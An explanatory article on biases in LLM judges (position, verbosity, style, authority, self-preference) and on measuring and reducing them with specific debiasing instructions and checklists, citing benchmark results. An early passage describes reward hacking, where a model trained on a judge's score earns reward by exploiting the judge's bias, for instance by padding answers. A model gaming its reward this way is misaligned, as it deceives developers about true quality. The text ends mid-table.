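# Debiasing LLM judges with explicit instructions and checklists: what the evidence shows

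## LLM judges, their biases, and two ways to change the prompt

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other language models. A developer supplies a question, one or more answers and a prompt that sets the rules. The judge returns a score, a choice or a label, often with a short explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive, on open-ended questions whose answers no simple program can check. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they are little help in grading open-ended writing such as a travel blog post.

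Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material being judged, C is the context around it (chiefly the prompt template), P is the model, E is the verdict, and ⊕ means that x and C go into the model together. Judges' verdicts shift with things that should not matter, such as the order or formatting of the answers. Two simple remedies change only C, leaving the model and the answers as they are. A developer can tell the judge to avoid a bias, or can replace the single overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no questions.

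Benchmarks are the most visible use of judges. MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of 80 multi-turn questions, uses a judge to grade chatbots' replies. HealthBench, which evaluates medical chat assistants, has 5,000 test cases and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, far more than doctors could check by hand for every new model. Developers also use judges to choose a model for a particular task.

In reinforcement learning, a judge's score can also serve as the reward that a model learns to maximise, and bias does more damage there than in a benchmark. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score as J = r + B + ε, where r is the true quality of the answer, B is the joint effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. In a benchmark, B misplaces some models in the ranking, but in training it allows reward hacking, where the model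 earns reward by raising B instead of r, for instance by padding its answers when the judge favours longer ones.

### Three formats for a verdict

Here are two answers to the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" Answer A is "No, not with the naked eye." Answer B is "Yes. It is the only human structure visible from the Moon." Answer A is correct, though it gives no reason.

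In **pairwise comparison** the judge sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A sound judge picks A. In **direct scoring** the judge sees one answer and gives it a number on a scale. Answer A might get 7 out of 10, with a remark that it is right but bare. In **checklist judging** the judge answers several yes-or-no questions about an answer, each of them a criterion. For answer A these might run as follows:

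- Does it reach the correct conclusion? Yes.
- Does it give a reason? No.
- Is every factual statement in it true? Yes.
- Does it keep to the question? Yes.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) defines a checklist's pass rate as the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions, so answer A scores 3/4, or 0.75. A developer can also weight some questions more heavily.

Both formats have drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs for every question, and fifty make 1,225. Direct scoring needs only one call per answer, but two answers of slightly different quality may both get an 8, and scores may shift when the developer switches to another judge model. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative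 Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) attribute the problems to unclear criteria, because "better" is ambiguous in a pairwise prompt and the quality behind a numeric score is hard to define. Using a checklist requires someone to write the criteria down.

The word "rubric" has no settled meaning in this field. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses it for a yes-or-no criterion, as does much of the work on training rewards. A scored rubric has the judge rate each criterion on a scale such as 1 to 5, which again raises the question of what each number means.

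### Eight biases

A judge is biased when a feature irrelevant to quality affects its verdict. Researchers usually look for a bias by adding such a feature to an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. The examples below are invented, and most use the Great Wall question.

| Bias | What moves the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The place of an answer or option in the prompt | The judge picks A when A comes first, and B when B comes first |
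| Verbosity | Extra length that adds no quality | An answer that repeats "no" in three different wordings beats a one-line "no" |
| Style | Formatting, when the content is the same | Two plain sentences lose to the same two sentences under a bold heading with bullet points |
| Authority | Citations or institutions, whether or not the claims are true | "A 2021 study at MIT confirmed that the Wall is visible" beats "No, not with the naked eye" |
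| Bandwagon | A statement about what most people believe | A note that 90% of readers chose B tips the verdict to B |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone | "Happily, yes!" beats "Sadly, no" |
| Confidence | The certainty of the wording | "Beyond any question, the Wall is visible" beats "I think it probably isn't" |
| Self-preference | Authorship by the judge or its model family | A Gemini judge rates a Gemini answer above an equally good Claude answer |

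Zheng and colleagues described position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias in 2023, taking the last term from social psychology. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, extended the list to twelve types, including authority, bandwagon and sentiment bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added confidence bias in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. It overlaps with authority bias, since both favour answers that sound expert. Yin and colleagues separate the two by forbidding citations in their confidence examples, so that only the assertive wording can sway the judge.

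Papers do not always define the same bias in the same way. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines sentiment bias as any difference in judgment caused by emotional tone, including marking down cheerful answers. Yin and colleagues count only a preference for positive framing. For style bias, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compares markdown with plain prose that has the same content. Yin and colleagues call this "formatting bias" and give the more polished layout, with typeset equations and labelled steps, to a wrong answer. Their test is a stricter check of whether layout can override correctness, while Soumik's isolates the preference for layout itself.

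Under most of these definitions, a preference is a bias only if the quality of the answer doesn't justify it. A longer answer may cover more, a citation may be real and relevant, and a judge's own answers may be better. Pombal and colleagues therefore count self-preference only where the judge favours its own outputs unjustly. They compare how often it overrates itself with how often it overrates unrelated models, so a judge that is equally lenient to all models doesn't count. Self-preference also extends to text from related models, such as larger or smaller models from the same series.

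Some of these features are easy to remove. A developer can shuffle the order of the answers or delete the note about the 90% of readers. Length, layout, citations and tone are harder to remove because they are part of the answer's text, and rewriting it risks changing what it claims. A developer can hide the author's name, but habits of phrasing may still reveal the author. For biases triggered by the text itself, changing the prompt is attractive because it leaves the answers as they are.

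### The two remedies

A plain prompt for a pairwise comparison can be very short:

> Read the question and the two answers below. Decide which answer is better. Reply with "A", "B" or "tie".

The first remedy adds a passage about one bias, in this case authority bias:

> Read the question and the two answers below, and decide which answer is better. **Beware of authority bias, the habit of trusting an answer because it names a study or an institution. The reference may be invented, and even a real one does not make a claim true. Do not mark an answer down for having no sources, since it can still be right. Weigh the claims themselves.** Reply with "A", "B" or "tie".

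This is a specific debiasing instruction because it names one bias, describes it and tells the judge to resist it. It also protects the plain answer, as several of Yin and colleagues' prompts do. A generic debiasing instruction, such as "Be fair and avoid any bias," asks only for objectivity without naming a bias.

Few judge prompts in real use are as bare as the plain one above. The default pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023 included instructions to be objective and to disregard the order, the length and the names of the assistants. The "standard" prompt that Yin and colleagues use as a baseline also has a line against bias. Experiments on debiasing instructions therefore often compare a brief general warning with a detailed one, which is a smaller change than adding a warning to a prompt that had none.

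The second remedy turns the same task into a checklist:

> Read the question and the answer below. Reply "yes" or "no" to each item.
> 1. Does the answer say that the Wall can't be seen from the Moon with the naked eye?
> 2. Does the answer give a reason?
> 3. Is every factual statement in the answer true?
> 4. Does the answer keep to the question?

The judge now reads one answer at a time, and the developer compares the scores afterwards to find the winner. Answer A gets three yeses and scores 0.75. Answer B gets one yes, for keeping to the question, and scores 0.25, so A wins.

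#### Why an instruction might work

Yin and colleagues hypothesize that a capable model already has knowledge of cognitive biases, and could explain authority bias if asked, but that an ordinary judging prompt does not lead it to use that knowledge. A warning would make the bias salient before the model gives its verdict. One objection comes from Huang and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback. Yin and colleagues reply that a bias is a systematic preference rather than a failure of reasoning, so the model already has what it needs to judge fairly and lacks only a prompt to use it.

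That reply holds only where the judge can assess the answer without the misleading feature. If the judge cannot determine whether the Wall is visible from the Moon, a warning to ignore the MIT study removes its only basis for a verdict, and the verdict becomes a guess. It also matters whether the bias shows in the judge's written reasoning. Ye and colleagues distinguish explicit biases, where the reasoning cites the feature ("this answer gives a source"), from implicit ones, which affect the verdict without being mentioned. A warning has a clear target when the bias is explicit, but it is less obvious that the judge could detect an implicit bias, even one named in the prompt.

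A warning can also cause overcorrection, where the judge penalises the feature it used to favour. For example, an answer with genuine, relevant sources might lose marks for having them. The developer also has to know which bias to name in the warning.

#### Why a checklist might work

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that checklists help because a yes-or-no question simplifies each judgment, limits the possible replies and leaves less to interpretation than a scale from 1 to 5. They contrast asking whether every word in a sentence is spelled correctly with asking how well the sentence follows the rules of grammar. Two judges could reasonably answer the grammar question quite differently, but they would have little to disagree about in the spelling question.

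The same narrowing should reduce the influence of irrelevant features. A judge asked "Which answer is better?" can mistake an invented citation for depth, rigour or helpfulness, but the citation has no bearing on whether the answer keeps to the topic. However, item 3 above asks whether every statement is true, and a judge that trusts citations can still be fooled there. The protection therefore varies by item and is probably weakest on the items that require the most judgment.

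Zhou and Tan note that yes-or-no items avoid the position bias of pairwise comparison by design, because the prompt contains only one answer. Pombal and colleagues add that the judge no longer has to calibrate a numeric scale. These points don't address any effect of question order, and they give little reason to expect self-preference to vanish, because the judge may still be reading its own text.

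A checklist also changes what the score measures. A quality missing from the list doesn't affect the score, even if a reader would value it, and an unbiased list can still reward the wrong answer if its items are poorly chosen. How the answers are combined also matters. CheckEval's score is the share of yes answers. Furuhashi and colleagues had the judge go through the items and then give its own overall verdict, which restores some of the discretion the items were meant to remove.

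### What lies outside the prompt

In the notation of Gu and colleagues, other remedies alter P or E. Some researchers train a model specifically for judging, such as Prometheus 2 or PandaLM, or clean a judge's training data so that it learns fewer biases. Others add a second model, such as the Reasoning-based Bias Detector of Yang and colleagues (2025), which is fine-tuned to check the judge's verdict for signs of bias and return an analysis for the judge to use in a second evaluation. This kind of training needs labelled examples, and Yin and colleagues argue that each new bias requires new examples, whereas a prompt needs only a description of the bias.

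Statistical correction adjusts the judge's results without changing the judge. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues (2024), which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This suits a leaderboard, where only the totals matter, but it does not correct individual verdicts, so it is less useful for deciding which of two answers to keep. It also requires a feature that a program can measure, and an authoritative tone is harder to measure than length.

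Some methods also rely only on prompting and leave the model unchanged, but call the judge more than once. In an order swap, the developer runs a pairwise comparison twice with the answers exchanged and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. In a self-critique pass, the judge checks its first verdict for bias and then decides again. Both methods require extra calls, while a debiasing instruction only adds a few lines to a call the developer already makes.

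## Measuring a judge's bias before and after a prompt change

A warning against a bias that the judge doesn't have corrects nothing, and it may still shift verdicts. A developer should therefore measure the bias before adding the warning, and measure it again afterwards:

1. Build test pairs for one bias, with the right verdict settled in advance.
2. Run the judge on them with its current prompt, showing each pair in both orders.
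3. Run it again with nothing changed, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
4. If the bias exceeds that noise and people don't share the preference, change the prompt and rerun the same pairs.
5. Count the verdicts that changed in each direction, then check agreement with people on a separate set of human-labelled pairs.

### Three measures of bias

The signed bias score uses pairs of equal quality, where a sound judge would declare a tie. Soumik defines it as

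b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers non-target)

The target is the answer with the feature under test, such as the longer one. Suppose a judge sees 50 equal pairs, picks the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 10 times, and declares a tie 10 times. Its bias score is b = 30/50 − 10/50 = +0.40. The score runs from −1 to +1, and a negative value means the judge favours the answer without the feature.

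Different sets of verdicts can produce the same score. Twenty choices of the longer answer and 30 ties also give +0.40. A judge that picks the longer answer 25 times and the shorter one 25 times scores zero, the same as a judge that declares 50 ties, even though the first judge never rated two answers as equal. It helps to keep the counts of longer, shorter and tied verdicts alongside the score.

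Accuracy on bias-injected pairs, the share in which the judge picks the correct answer, is a harsher test because a misleading cue favours the wrong answer. One of Yin and colleagues' questions asks what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer says plainly that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites "Sokolov et al." as having documented that phones die. With the standard prompt and 500 pairs per bias, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.990 against confident wording but 0.788 against invented authority. Gemma 4 26B A4B scored 0.510 against authority, which is about chance. Yin and colleagues also rewrote the correct answers to sound casual or hesitant, so you can't tell from a low score whether the citation attracted the judge or the tone of the correct answer put it off.

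A judge can also give a wrong verdict because it lacks the knowledge to assess the pair. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* accounts for this by also testing each pair before injecting the cue. Its bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the cue is added. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 of 3,777 correct verdicts became wrong, a rate of 10.2%. For the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was about 35%. But 291 of Claude's verdicts also went from wrong to right, even though the cues should have made the task harder, so some of its 10.2% is probably random variation.

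Consistency under exchanged order is the share of answer pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict when the answers are swapped. On Yin and colleagues' pairs it was 0.874 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.837 for Gemma 4 and 0.800 for gpt-oss-120b. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four outcomes in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. The judge is consistent if it picks the same answer in both orders or declares a tie in both. It is inconsistent if it picks the same slot both times, so that a different answer wins each time (a full reversal), or if it declares a tie in only one order (a one-sided tie). Adding a tie option to the prompt can turn full reversals into one-sided ties, so a developer who counts only reversals may overestimate the improvement.

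### Baseline scores for five judges

Soumik's controlled dataset starts from 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers for the length, position and style pairs. Each length pair contains a base answer and an expanded version, which average 64 and 178 words respectively. Each position pair contains the same answer twice. Each style pair contains a markdown version and a plain prose version. The markdown version originally came first in every pair, so Soumik added 50 mirrored copies and averaged the results from the two orders. Another 25 pairs use truncated answers, and 150 test self-preference, for a total of 375 pairs.

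The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so all five judges are now old models. The table gives their scores with a minimal prompt that asked for a verdict and a reason.

| Judge | Style bias | Verbosity bias | Complete answer preferred to truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
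| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges. Soumik concludes that style bias is the largest bias in every judge, but the scores support this for only four, since Llama's verbosity bias is slightly larger.

The verbosity scores come from a corrected calculation that uses each answer's actual length. The expansion was meant to be longer than the base answer, but it was shorter in 16 of the 50 pairs. An earlier calculation treated the expansion as the longer answer in every pair and suggested that every judge preferred concise answers, a claim that still appears in one passage of the paper. Anyone who has a model write test pairs should check the lengths too, because the model may not have followed its instructions.

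With only 50 length pairs, the 95% interval around a score near zero is about ±0.28 if the judge declares few ties, so Claude's −0.12 may reflect no preference. Llama's +0.44 and Gemini Pro's +0.40 are too large to attribute to sampling error alone.

Soumik's finding of negligible position bias comes from identical answers, an easy case because a judge can notice the match and declare a tie. Order matters much more when the answers differ but are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare news summaries of equal length without a tie option. Swapping the order fully reversed the verdict on a share of pairs that ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44.4% for the small Qwen3-4B. The quality gap between answers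 helps explain the contrast with Soumik's result. *A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found across 15 judges that this gap strongly affects position bias.

A signed score can also hide reversals, because those in opposite directions cancel out. If a judge favours the first slot on half the pairs and the second slot on the other half, its position score is zero even though every verdict depends on order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as the distance between the first slot's win rate and 50%. Among its 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score, 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B had the highest, 0.192. Gemini favoured neither slot overall, but it could still have reversed many verdicts when the order changed.

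The right wording for a warning depends on the direction of the judge's bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries depended on order. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of these pairs and the first slot both times in one. Telling this judge not to favour the first answer would not address its bias toward the second. The direction can also change with the prompt's layout. Zarei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the summary next to the source article, which was the second when the article came after the summaries and the first when it came before them.

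### Length and completeness

A judge that picks longer answers may be responding to length or to content. Soumik tries to distinguish the two with expansion and truncation pairs. An expansion adds elaboration but no new facts, so the judge should give it no extra credit. For the truncation pairs, Soumik cut thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length at a sentence boundary, so the longer answer in each pair is more complete.

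| What the judge responds to | Expansion pairs | Truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Content | Declares a tie or picks the shorter answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Neither | Shows no preference | Picks at random |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fit the second row. They showed no clear preference for padded answers, yet they picked the complete answer in at least 96% of truncation pairs, so they must have responded to something besides length. That could be missing content or an abrupt ending.

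The evidence is weaker for the two Gemini models and Llama. Soumik argues that their success on truncation pairs shows that they aren't just responding to length when they judge expansion pairs. But a judge that only counted words would produce the same pattern, as the first row shows. Separating the two explanations would require pairs in which the shorter answer is the more complete one. The truncation set is also small; Llama's 88% is 22 correct verdicts out of 25.

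A developer who has no constructed pairs can equalise the length of real answers and see how much of the preference for longer ones remains. Zarei and colleagues did this with summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. They then had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to 10% of its article's length, with a program counting the words. The longer summary's share fell to 57%, when the average gap between winner and loser was about one word. Length was clearly associated with the verdicts, though some of the longer drafts may also have been better.

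The same results show how much the size of a bias depends on the measure. A 74% win rate equals b = +0.48 among decided pairs, but the correlation between the length gap and the verdict was only about +0.25. A developer comparing two prompts or two papers needs to use the same measure for both.

### Checking whether people share the preference

Human readers may also prefer longer or better-formatted answers, sometimes with good reason. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 usually preferred longer answers, but so did the people in their comparison data. They therefore measured the judge's agreement with people separately for cases where people chose the longer answer and cases where they chose the shorter one. Agreement was high in the first group and low in the second, because the judges kept picking the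 longer answer. On the resulting measure, where zero means equal agreement in both groups, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

For style, Soumik and a second annotator chose between the markdown and prose versions in 30 pairs, shown in random order. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. These rates suggest that four of the five judges favor markdown much more than readers' own preferences would justify.

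Comparing markdown rates alone makes Llama look closer to the annotators than it was. The annotators declared no ties, so their 57% markdown rate gives b = +0.14. Llama declared many ties but chose prose only 3% of the time, which gives b = +0.70. However, its score over all the style pairs was +0.40, so these 30 pairs may not be typical.

The check is too small to establish a human baseline. Soumik's interval of ±13 points (roughly 44% to 70%) treats the 60 verdicts as independent, although they come from two people. The annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, and one chose markdown 63% of the time while the other chose it half the time. Soumik also excluded a third annotator, who had picked the first answer all 30 times. Gemini Pro's 97% is high enough that a gap would remain even if the human rate were somewhat different. But the check can't show how large the gap is, or whether it would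 hold for readers who use markdown every day.

An overall bias score also can't show whether formatting deserves more credit for some kinds of question. Gemini Pro's style score was +1.00 in mathematics but +0.25 in creative writing, while Claude's was +1.00 in mathematics and zero in creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the measured bias is sound judgment. GPT-4o's overall score of +0.10 averages topic scores that point in opposite directions, including +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. A general warning against markdown could improve its verdicts on factual questions and worsen them on creative writing. Each topic score rests on 20 judgments, so a developer would need more pairs before writing separate instructions for each topic.

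### How large a change must be

Since both prompts run on the same pairs, the developer can use a paired test. McNemar's test looks only at pairs where the new prompt turned a wrong verdict right or a right one wrong. With m changes of the first kind and k of the second, the usual formula is

χ² = (|m − k| − 1)² / (m + k)

A χ² value above 3.84 means p < 0.05. Suppose a new prompt corrects 30 of 400 verdicts and makes 14 others wrong. Accuracy rises by 16 verdicts, or 4 percentage points, and χ² is 5.1, so the gain is significant. A prompt that corrects 60 verdicts and makes 44 others wrong also gains 4 points, but χ² is only 2.2, because a net gain of 16 is more likely to arise by chance when more verdicts change in both directions.

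Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect a gain of 4 to 5 points with 80% power, meaning a real gain of that size would reach significance four times out of five. This assumes the prompt changes 40 to 50 verdicts. If it changes 100, the detectable gain rises to about 7 points. A non-significant gain of 2 points with 400 pairs is weak evidence for or against a real improvement.

Yin and colleagues report no confidence intervals for their accuracies, but with 500 pairs, the 95% interval is about ±2 points at 95% accuracy and nearly ±4 at 79%. Differences of a point or less between prompts deserve little weight unless the paired counts show that almost all the changes went the same way.

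*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests the common statistical methods for fewer than 100 items on simulated and real evaluation data. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is designed for small counts, and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two prompts. It warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, because they were usually too narrow with so few items. Soumik uses bootstrap intervals throughout, so those for sets of 25 and 50 pairs are probably too narrow.

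A judge can give different verdicts when the same prompt is run again. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, the setting that should minimise randomness. About 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped between runs, compared with 5 to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere. At a 5% rate, around 20 verdicts in a set of 400 could change by chance, which is a large part of the 40 to 50 changes in Soumik's estimate.

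Running the old prompt a second time gives the developer a baseline for how often verdicts change when the prompt doesn't. Ye and colleagues report both the share of verdicts that stay the same after they add a biasing cue and the share that stay the same on a plain repeat. The output format also needs to stay fixed, because if a new prompt changes how often verdict extraction fails, accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to bias. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, a program failed to extract about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from free text, and he later made the judges return a structured field.

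Testing many prompts or judges makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 is 64%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction ranks the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. In Soumik's comparison of remedies, five of 20 combinations of judge and remedy had p-values below 0.05, and three remained significant after this correction. A developer who tries ten wordings of a warning and keeps the best one runs the same risk and should test that wording on new pairs.

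### Lower bias and higher agreement with people

A judge that declares every pair a tie has a bias score of zero and perfect consistency, but it is useless. Zarei and colleagues therefore present their order-swap results only as evidence of self-consistency. If a judge reverses its verdict when the order is swapped, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but matching verdicts can both be wrong.

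High agreement with people doesn't guarantee low bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* compares two trained scoring models that were 83.1% and 83.0% accurate on ordinary pairs. After bias injection, the first lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the second lost 11.4%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that choosing a judge only by its agreement with human preferences can hide its individual habits.

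A prompt change can also improve a judge's agreement with people without reducing its bias. When Soumik gave Claude Sonnet 4 a longer prompt with an order swap, its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style bias went from +0.68 to +0.73 and its verbosity score moved from −0.12 to +0.14. Reducing a bias that people share can also lower agreement, since a judge that stops rewarding length may agree less often with readers who still do.

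Arawjo's simulations show why a judge's agreement with human raters is a poor guarantee that conclusions drawn from its scores are correct. For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A judge can follow human ratings closely and still score every long answer slightly too high, which is enough to rank a wordy model above an equally good concise one. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of at least 15 items and using their labels to estimate and correct the judge's error.

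## Telling the judge which bias to avoid

When a judge shows a bias that people don't share, the easiest correction to try is adding a few lines to its prompt. These lines can take four forms, illustrated here with examples that address verbosity bias in a judge that grades maths answers.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Request for objectivity | "Be fair and objective." |
| Named bias with a definition | "Beware of verbosity bias, the habit of preferring a longer answer because it is longer." |
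| Counter-rule | "Do not penalise short answers." |
| Restated criterion | "Judge only the final number." |

The list runs from weakest to strongest, meaning that each form leaves the judge less to work out than the one before. A request for objectivity doesn't identify the feature to ignore. A definition identifies it, a counter-rule also specifies how to treat it, and a restated criterion gives the judge something else to decide on. The order isn't based on measured effect, because the tests described below combine several forms in one prompt.

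A restated criterion can work even if the judge does not detect its own bias, since a judge that checks only the final number does not need to consider the length of the working. But few tasks have a criterion that narrow. A wedding speech, for example, should not be graded only on its factual claims.

### Fairness lines and rules in 2023 and 2024

The default prompt used by Zheng and colleagues included instructions not to let order, length or the assistants' names affect the verdict, but the judges of 2023 were still strongly biased. To test position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases. When the researchers renamed the two assistants, its consistency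 rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second answer instead, even though the prompt included an instruction to disregard names.

The line about length also did not stop the weaker judges from favoring padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and placed the reworded copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Zheng and colleagues did not test the judges without the fairness lines, so the results show that the lines were not enough, but not whether they helped. Adding three worked examples of good judgments raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, at four times the cost per call.

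Ye and colleagues kept the same fairness lines in the pairwise prompt of CALM, their framework for measuring twelve biases. Among six judges from 2024, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed ranged from 57% for ChatGPT to 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recommend "specific protective phrases", such as telling the judge to disregard the identity of the person it is evaluating. However, the prompt-based remedy they tested was to have a model check a judging prompt for bias before it is used.

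The detection results bear on the hypothesis that judges can recognise biases they still show. When asked to look for the bandwagon cue, GPT-4-Turbo identified it in every case and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 92%. As judges, the same two models kept their original verdicts in only 64% and 61% of cases after Ye and colleagues added a majority opinion, compared with 86% and 92% when the judgement was simply repeated. A specific instruction is supposed to close this gap between recognising the cue and resisting it.

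#### The LLMBar rules

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of prompts with and without such instructions in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't, though the wrong one is often longer or more polished. In one pair, the user asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The correct answer is just "96", and the wrong one is a tidy explanation of the general formula.

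Zeng and colleagues added three rules to a plain prompt. The first restates the criterion by telling the judge to consider whether an answer carries out the instruction before considering its helpfulness, detail and other qualities. The second counters padding by requiring that an answer contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The third is mostly a request for objectivity. It tells the judge to avoid any bias and ignore the order of the answers, since each is "equally likely" to be the better one.

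| Judge | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules | Same verdict in both orders, without rules | Same verdict in both orders, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.2% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 64.9% | 68.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 41.5% | 45.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 47.7% | 49.2% | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 41.4% | 40.8% | 56.7% | 63.3% |

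Guessing would score 50%. Three-quarters of the pairs come from an adversarial set that Zeng and colleagues built by keeping pairs that misled ChatGPT judges. This helps explain ChatGPT's low scores.

The rules raised accuracy for four of the five judges, and the details suggest that most of the gain came from restating the criterion. GPT-4 gained 14.5 points on pairs where the wrong answer responded to a neighbouring question, as in the cube example, and the rules about carrying out the instruction apply directly to those pairs. It gained only 1.1 points on pairs where GPT-4 itself had written an answer that looked right but was unhelpful or incorrect. The line about order did not reliably make judgments more consistent, as consistency fell for PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2.

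Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried a different use of the prompt on the same benchmark. Instead of telling GPT-4 to ignore polish, they had it score superficial quality separately and then subtracted part of that score:

corrected score = quality score − α × superficial score

The method first puts both scores on a common scale, and α sets the strength of the correction. Average accuracy rose from 65.2% to between 69.1% and 69.8%, depending on how the prompt described superficial quality. But on the 100 pairs from ordinary preference data, accuracy fell from 88.0% to between 82.0% and 83.5%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fluency and detail are partly real quality, so a judge shouldn't discard them altogether. Above an α of about 0.8, accuracy fell on the adversarial pairs as well. A written instruction to ignore polish carries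 a similar risk, and developers can't reduce its strength by lowering a parameter like α.

### Specific against generic instructions in 2026

Yin and colleagues ran a broader test of three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B A4B) on seven biases, with about 500 samples for each bias. The samples for position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias came from Yang and colleagues' earlier work on a trained bias detector. Yin and colleagues built the other three sets from questions with a known correct and incorrect answer.

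Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote both answers in each new pair. For authority bias, it added one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to the wrong answer, without changing the claim. For confidence bias, it presented the wrong answer to a question about hair and fingernails after death as "an indisputable fact" and kept the correct one tentative. For formatting bias, it gave the wrong solution to a maths problem a polished layout and left the correct one in plain text. The researchers randomised the order of the answers and read 50 rewritten examples per bias to check that the facts hadn't changed.

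The standard prompt tells the judge to "avoid any potential bias" and be as objective as possible, which closely matches the third LLMBar rule. Because every condition includes a warning, an improvement shows only what a specific instruction adds to a generic one. No change could mean that the generic warning had already reduced the bias as much as the specific one would, or that neither had any effect.

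Each specific instruction is a numbered list that combines three of the four forms. The instructions for authority and verbosity bias are below, mostly paraphrased.

| Form | Authority bias | Verbosity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Restated criterion | Find the factually correct answer. Ignore style, tone and references. | "Focus ONLY on whether the final mathematical answer is correct." |
| Named bias with a definition | Authority bias means trusting an answer for its academic sources, famous institutions or scholarly wording, even if its claims are false. | Verbosity bias means preferring the longer and more detailed answer whether or not it is right. |
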